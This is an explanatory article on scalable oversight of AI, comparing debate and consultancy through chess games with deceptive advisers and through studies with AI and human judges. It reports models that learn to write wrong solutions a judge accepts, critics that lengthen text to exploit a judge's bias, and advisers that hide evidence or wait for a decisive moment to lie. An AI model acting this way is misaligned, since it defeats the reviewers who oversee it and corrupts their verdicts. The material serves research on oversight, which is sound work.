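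or a probability of 86%. But a patient liar might make bad suggestions only 2% of the time until the decisive moment. Then the same ten good suggestions give odds of

(1/2) × (0.9/0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

or 18%. An honest adviser would probably have slipped by then, so the perfect record now counts against the adviser. A player who doesn't know how patient the liars are can't tell which calculation applies.

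Max had the opposite experience to Alex. By the end he was sure, correctly, that one adviser, Blake, was lying. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar, but when Zane corrected him, he identified the second with 90% confidence. He had still lost, after following Blake's advice at the decisive moment.

That moment came at move 22. Max, playing Black, was three pawns ahead, and his knight could take a rook in the corner. Blake recommended the capture. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted it was a horrible blunder, but time was running short and Max took the rook immediately. White then took his queen.

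### Objections to the games

Max was unfamiliar with chess notation and twice played a different move from the one his advisers appear to have meant. Zane saw this confusion and the shortage of time as flaws in the test. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who rely on experts in real life are also confused and hurried, and that a good adviser has to anticipate their errors. Others replied that a beginner who misreads notation would probably lose even with three honest advisers.

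Both sides have a point, because they want to measure different things. The loss is fair evidence about how a beginner does with this mixture of advisers, but poor evidence about the effect of lying, because there was no matching game with three honest advisers. The same commenter pointed out that if fear of being deceived had kept Max from stopping for a lesson in notation, that would also have been an effect of lying. But Conor and Zane both explained some notation during the game.

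Another disagreement was about chess engines, which Zane banned because the advisers were supposed to give their own reasoning. One commenter thought an engine would help liars set deeper traps but also help the honest adviser refute them, and couldn't say which effect would be larger. Another argued that liars would win easily if only they had engines, but that the honest adviser might benefit more if everyone had one, since engines look for good moves and a liar has to invent supporting details that others can check. A third suggested giving each adviser three uses per game, so that a liar could save them for the betrayal.

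This matters for reviewing a superhuman agent, where the advisers will usually be stronger than any person. But an adviser who consults an engine may not know why it prefers a move. One commenter didn't think this was much of a problem, because people who play with engine assistance can still give reasons for their moves, even if the reasons are sometimes wrong. Zane replied that these players would be making up plausible reasons afterwards, not giving the engine's actual reasons. An adviser can sometimes find the real reason by following the engine's line, particularly for tactics, but at other times even an honest adviser would have to guess.

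People also complained about testing whole games. Over a whole game, a player can learn which advisers are honest by seeing how their earlier advice worked out, which may be impossible when one error is fatal. A dishonest adviser also has nothing to gain by lying about most moves. Several people therefore suggested using single positions in which strong players agree on the best move and weak players don't.

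### Debate and consultancy

Researchers study the same problem with two simpler arrangements. In a debate, two strong advisers argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In a consultancy, one strong adviser argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer in half of the cases. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

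A search tree suits debate well. Take the claim that the Tug of War agent's chosen action is worth at least 0.6. Checking this without help requires the reviewer to look at 40 predicted states. With a defender and a critic, one may be enough:

1. The critic names the enemy reply that does the most damage, out of ten.
2. The defender names the agent's best follow-up, out of five.
3. The critic names the enemy's best answer to that, out of three.
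4. The judge decides whether the state they have reached is worth at least 0.6.

If the claim is true, the defender can always answer the critic's first choice with a follow-up that keeps the value at 0.6 or above; otherwise, the critic can always reach a state worth less. The two are in effect playing the game that minimax analyses, so the judge never has to see the rest of the tree.

This works only if both advisers find their best choices. A critic that misses the damaging reply lets a false claim stand. The advisers must also differ in what they overlook. Two copies of KataGo would probably both rate a vulnerable ring of stones as safe, so neither would raise the objection.

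### A dispute that ends in a checkable position

Max's blunder shows how well this can work in chess. The position before it, rebuilt from the moves of the game, is

`r3k2r/p6p/2pp1p2/4p2p/3p4/1P1P1P2/P1n1PQq1/RN1K1R2 b kq - 1 22`

Black's queen on g2 stands next to White's queen on f2, and Black's knight on c2 attacks the rook on a1. A full search of this position would cover thousands of continuations, but a critic needs only two:

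- Black's knight takes the rook, and White's queen takes Black's queen.
- Black's queen takes White's queen, White's rook takes back, and then Black's knight takes the other rook.

Both lines end with Black's queen gone and Black's knight on a1. The only difference in material is that White still has a queen in the first line. A beginner can play through both on a board in a minute and see that Black should trade queens first, so the judge doesn't need to know which adviser is honest.

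### When the last position is beyond the judge

The same method failed in another informal test from November 2023. In *AI debate*, one person wrote the arguments of a truthful and a deceptive adviser about the same chess position, and invited readers to choose between them. The truthful adviser recommended a modest pawn move by White, h3. The deceptive one recommended h4, and said that Black couldn't safely reply by taking the pawn on g4 because of this line:

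`h4 fxg4, Bh7+ Kh8, Ng6+ Kxh7, Nxf8+ Kg8, Nxe6`

Every move in the line is legal, and White comes out ahead in material, with a rook for a knight and a pawn once Black recaptures. One reader questioned both advisers at length, set traps for them, and chose h4 with 75% confidence. The engine rated h4 a blunder that left Black ahead by the equivalent of two pawns, whereas h3 left White ahead by the same amount.

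The reader followed the line correctly but couldn't judge the final position. Even after looking six moves ahead with an engine, they didn't see why Black was winning. The truthful adviser came close to explaining it when the reader asked about a different move. The adviser said that the same captures would then win material for White, but that Black would be slightly better because the position was blocked and the knight was strong. The reader never asked the truthful adviser about h4 and the capture on g4, so the advisers never directly disagreed about that position.

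If it had, the critic could have continued the line until White lost something obvious, but that might have taken many more moves, with new disputes about alternatives along the way. One commenter on Max's game objected to debate in general because, when the gap in ability is too large, the judge can follow only general principles, and both sides can appeal to those. The objection is strong for positions like this one, where each side can offer a sensible principle, but weak for Max's position, where no general principle makes up for losing a queen.

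The judge can settle a debate about a Tug of War tree if the critic steers it to a state with a healing base, but not if the two sides disagree about whether a legal state is worth 0.5 or 0.6.

The same webpage had a second position, with a fixed-length debate about a move for Black. Three readers, who gave their ratings as about 1450, 1900 and 2100 on various scales, all chose the deceptive adviser's move. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writer admitted that the two moves were close in strength. The writer also had to supply the truthful adviser's arguments and, despite knowing the right move, did not make a good case for it. The readers found some of the arguments unconvincing, and one began to distrust the truthful adviser because it had overlooked the best continuation.

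### What AI judges have shown

Researchers have mostly tested debate with a weak language model as the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive. The largest such study in 2024 was Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. It sampled 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets, which covered reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and other subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and either the same model or a weaker one judged.

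Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every set. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy was easy to beat, since the right answer always has an advocate in a debate but had one only half the time in their consultancies. Judges also did better with debate than with no advice when the advisers could read an article that the judges couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

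They then looked separately at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone adviser was about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent was present, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. That could be a good trade-off for a reviewer looking for errors in an agent that is usually right.

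Those models are now old. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer ones on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, to see whether debate could supply the rewards a developer gives a model for good answers during training. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge labelled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

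The table gives the change in the judge's score when a critic took part. The score averages how well the judge identified right and wrong solutions, combining precision and recall for each. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a reviewed set of correct verdicts:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
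|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The range for the third pair reflects two versions of the judge's instructions. The small changes for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

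In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A typical useful objection was an input on which the proposed program failed, much like the short chess line that refutes Max's capture. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to show which of these differences matters.

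A single message from the critic gave all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A second independent consultant in place of the critic helped less than the critic did, at least on the programming problems. This suggests that a reviewer with limited time should ask for one specific objection and check it.

Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the labels were, but didn't train a model on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with rewards from an AI judge (RLAIF). With no critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic that received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy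 was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards.

The critic also learned to mislead. In early runs with no length limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The researchers had to cap criticisms at 150 words. Rewarding a program for finding faults can also teach it to invent them, so a reviewer can't assume the critic is the honest adviser.

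All three studies used AI judges instead of people, and the tasks were questions, programs and puzzles, so the studies are not direct evidence about people reviewing search trees. A search tree has one advantage over most of those tasks, because the advisers can point to an exact state in an existing record.

### What human judges have shown

Two recent trials with people also used ordinary factual claims. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims about the disease before and after advice from GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

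The consultancy average combines two very different accuracy rates. Rahman and colleagues' subgroup results imply that people ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, but only 37% of the time when it didn't. In about half of the 140 sessions where a person began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the person changed their mind.

If q is the share of cases in which a lone adviser is right, these figures predict

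accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This equals the 70.1% from debate when q is about 0.70. A lone adviser who is right more often than that should give better overall accuracy than a debate, assuming people respond to it in the same way. A superhuman chess program is right much more often than that. But a reviewer is looking for the rare cases where the program is wrong, and in those cases the reviewer's predicted accuracy is 37%.

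According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in an earlier experiment agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate when the consultants were assigned answers without regard to the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how human consultants in a 2023 study misled their judges, often by obscuring the relevant evidence. An adviser could do the same with a search tree by steering a reviewer away from the branch that contains the error.

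*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers had about half of the participants start with a mistaken view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

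The improvement from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but part of it may come from the low starting point. With two possible answers, accuracy would also have risen from 41.3% to about 50% if people had dropped their views and tossed a coin. The percentages are consistent with 92 people, of whom 53 were right at the end. If all 92 had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy is also small enough to be due to chance at these sample sizes.

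When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read a debate and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Reviewers would therefore do better to record their verdicts separately and vote than to talk until they agree, although they would still share any blind spots that come from playing worse than the agent.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. When the judges were not told to hold a particular view, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results from an AI judge are therefore a poor guide to how much a debate would help a person.
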